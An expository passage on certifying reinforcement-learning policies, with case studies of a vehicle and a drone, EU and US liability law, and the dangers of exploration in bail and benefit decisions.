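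| | Requirement | Developers' test | General verification | Start near the obstacle | Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The policy met all three requirements in general, but missed two of them when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should revise its training and testing plans. The example doesn't include a retrained policy or a real vehicle.

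The method worked as intended, because the independent tests found a weakness that the developers' own test had missed. But a success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 57% to 63%. If the measured rate stayed at 60.2%, the developers would need about 160,000 trials to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 60%. The failure near the obstacle is uncertain too, since a success rate of 57.6% in 250 trials is compatible with a true rate of 63%.

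The second requirement is that the vehicle "will not be in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 timesteps", which seems to set a limit for every mission. The test results are only averages, so using them to claim compliance in a safety case would confuse a limit on the average with a limit on each mission.

The Markov model leaves these gaps open. PRISM calculates exact results for the model, but the team estimated the model's probabilities from trials and left out much of the vehicle's state. The requirements must also be translated correctly into formulas. The printed formulas swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so they literally require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest a misprint, but the same error in a real safety case would invalidate the formal check.

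### A drone in the wind

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts another established method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then ask how an action could create a hazard. A drone, for example, might fail to avoid a tree, swerve when there is no tree, react too late or turn too weakly.

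In a conventional system, analysts can trace unsafe actions to particular components, but a neural network has no separate part for avoiding trees. RL-STPA divides the mission into phases, such as takeoff, obstacle avoidance and landing, and tests the trained policy in each phase with added disturbances. The analysts use the failures to set operating limits and revise the training.

Senczyszyn and colleagues trained a simulated drone with PPO for 20 million steps to deliver packages in a forest. With one tree in its way, it succeeded on every flight in still air and in wind of 2.25 metres per second. Its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. A cluster of three trees reduced the success rate to 90% even without wind. Most failures occurred because the drone turned too weakly or too strongly.

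From this, the researchers conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second if obstacles do not vary in size. That conclusion goes further than their evidence. All 20 of their flights in still air succeeded, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. At 4.5 metres per second, the drone failed about one flight in 20. It also came closer to the tree than the required 25 centimetres on flights that counted as successes.

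The researchers then added training in wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but have not published the results. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find every way a policy might fail. Although neither RL-STPA nor AMLAS-RL gives a proven limit on how often a neural network policy causes harm, both give a regulator something specific to check, such as a wind limit or a starting position that causes trouble.

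### Who pays for the harm

Under the revised EU Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can be liable when its delivery drone swerves into a pedestrian, even if no programmer wrote an instruction to swerve. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

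Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. Anyone else who substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control, for example by retraining its policy, can become liable as its manufacturer.

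A pedestrian could find it nearly impossible to prove that a neural network is defective. A court can therefore order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume that there was a defect, or that the defect contributed to the accident, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

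The manufacturer's best defence may be that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. A developer could argue that no practical amount of testing would have revealed a one-in-a-million failure. The claimant could reply that researchers have known for years that such policies fail in rare situations, and that a shield would have prevented this failure. It is unclear which argument courts will accept, and member states can exclude the defence.

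The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. A bank's client who loses money through a trading agent has to rely on a contract or national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

In the United States, liability depends mainly on state law, and the plaintiff often has to show that the design was unreasonable. Many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A classic test for negligence, from a 1947 federal case about a barge, compares the burden B of a precaution with the probability P and size L of the loss it would prevent. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

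B < P × L

Suppose a shield costs $50 per drone per year and reduces the yearly chance of an injury from one in 5,000 to one in 50,000. If an injury costs $1 million on average, the shield prevents $180 of expected harm per drone each year, so a manufacturer that leaves it out is probably negligent. If the shield cost $500, leaving it out might be reasonable. As shields become cheaper or easier to compute, an unshielded policy therefore becomes harder to defend in court.

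Courts can also divide responsibility. In 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a fatal crash in 2019. The driver had switched on Tesla's driver-assistance system and then reached for his phone. The case did not concern reinforcement learning, but the question of how to divide responsibility would also arise if a learned policy and a distracted supervisor both failed.

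Designers also have to keep an agent within the law when a violation causes no physical harm. Ashton (2020), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, notes that constraints in safe reinforcement learning usually concern physical safety, and examines those that regulation imposes. Subtracting the fine for an offence from the reward is not enough, because the law forbids the offence regardless of any gain. As with the slippery cliff, the agent would still commit the offence whenever it gained more than the expected fine.

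### Reasonable safety instead of proof

None of these rules requires proof that an accident is impossible. US device law requires reasonable assurance of safety, the AI Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and the negligence test compares expected costs. A developer can therefore argue that the missing guarantee matters little in law, because good statistics and outside safeguards are enough.

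Inspectors can assess the safety of many machines without knowing much about the learned policy. Suppose a factory robot runs a learned policy, and a separate, conventional controller cuts the power if the arm moves too fast or leaves its permitted area. An inspector can assess that controller with familiar methods. EASA also accepts that engineers may never fully understand some models, and provides for reducing the remaining risk by other means.

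The reply is weaker for a machine that has no safe way to stop. An airliner can't cut its engines in mid-air when its policy outputs an odd action, so it needs a second system that can fly and land it. If that system is good enough to certify, the learned policy has to offer enough extra performance to justify the added cost. Statistics also help less, because the acceptable failure rates are so low and every new version of the policy needs new evidence. A developer may well meet the legal standard eventually, but conventional controllers already have an established route to approval.

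### Decisions about people's rights

There is little evidence that any court or agency uses reinforcement learning to decide people's legal rights. Some US judges consult risk scores when setting bail or sentences, but these scores are statistical predictions from past cases and involve no trial-and-error exploration. Judges and officials also use language models, which are trained partly through reinforcement learning, but that training does not involve trying out decisions on the people in their cases.

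In the clearest government use, Greece used a system called Eva in the summer of 2020 to choose which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. Eva explored by deliberately using some tests on groups of travellers on which it had little data, and for most of those tested the intrusion was no more than a swab.

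Exploration would do far more harm in a bail court. Suppose an agent chooses between release and detention in 10,000 cases and explores using the epsilon-greedy rule with ε = 0.1. It would choose the option it rated lower in about 500 cases. Some people would go to jail even though the agent had rated release higher, and others would go free even though it had rated them dangerous. A person who loses a job or custody of a child while in jail may never get it back, so the environment has traps.

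It is hard to see how a court could justify exploration in decisions about people. US courts consider the risk of a wrong decision in a person's case when they decide how much protection that person is due before the state takes away liberty or benefits. Exploration deliberately increases this risk to improve later decisions about other people. The person is also entitled to reasons, and a random choice by the program is not an acceptable one. EU data protection law generally prohibits fully automated decisions with legal effects, with exceptions that require safeguards.

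The AI Act allows providers to test high-risk systems under real conditions before putting them on the market, but the people affected must normally give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The law enforcement exception to consent applies only if the test has no negative effect on those people. These conditions rule out training an agent by letting it jail people.

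The law permits some experiments in this area. In the Manhattan Bail Project of 1961, researchers interviewed defendants, identified those they thought judges could safely release without bail, and chose at random which of them to recommend for release. Judges still decided every case, and nobody was jailed because of a random draw alone. An agent could in principle learn from a design like this, but only slowly and only about the effect of its advice.

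Training on past records avoids experiments, but the records show only what happened after the decision the judge made. If a judge detained someone, nobody knows whether that person would have committed a crime if released. An agent trained only on these records has to guess, and its guesses are least reliable for the kinds of people whom judges nearly always detained. The designer also has to choose a reward. If the agent loses points for crimes by people it releases but not for needless detention, the policy with the highest return is to detain everyone.

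External safeguards are harder to design for legal decisions about people than for a factory robot. A simple controller can keep a robot out of a forbidden area, but no comparably simple check can detect a wrongful detention, because deciding whether a detention is wrongful is the judge's whole task. Someone who loses a disability benefit can also demand reasons specific to their own case, which a low error rate across all claimants does not provide.
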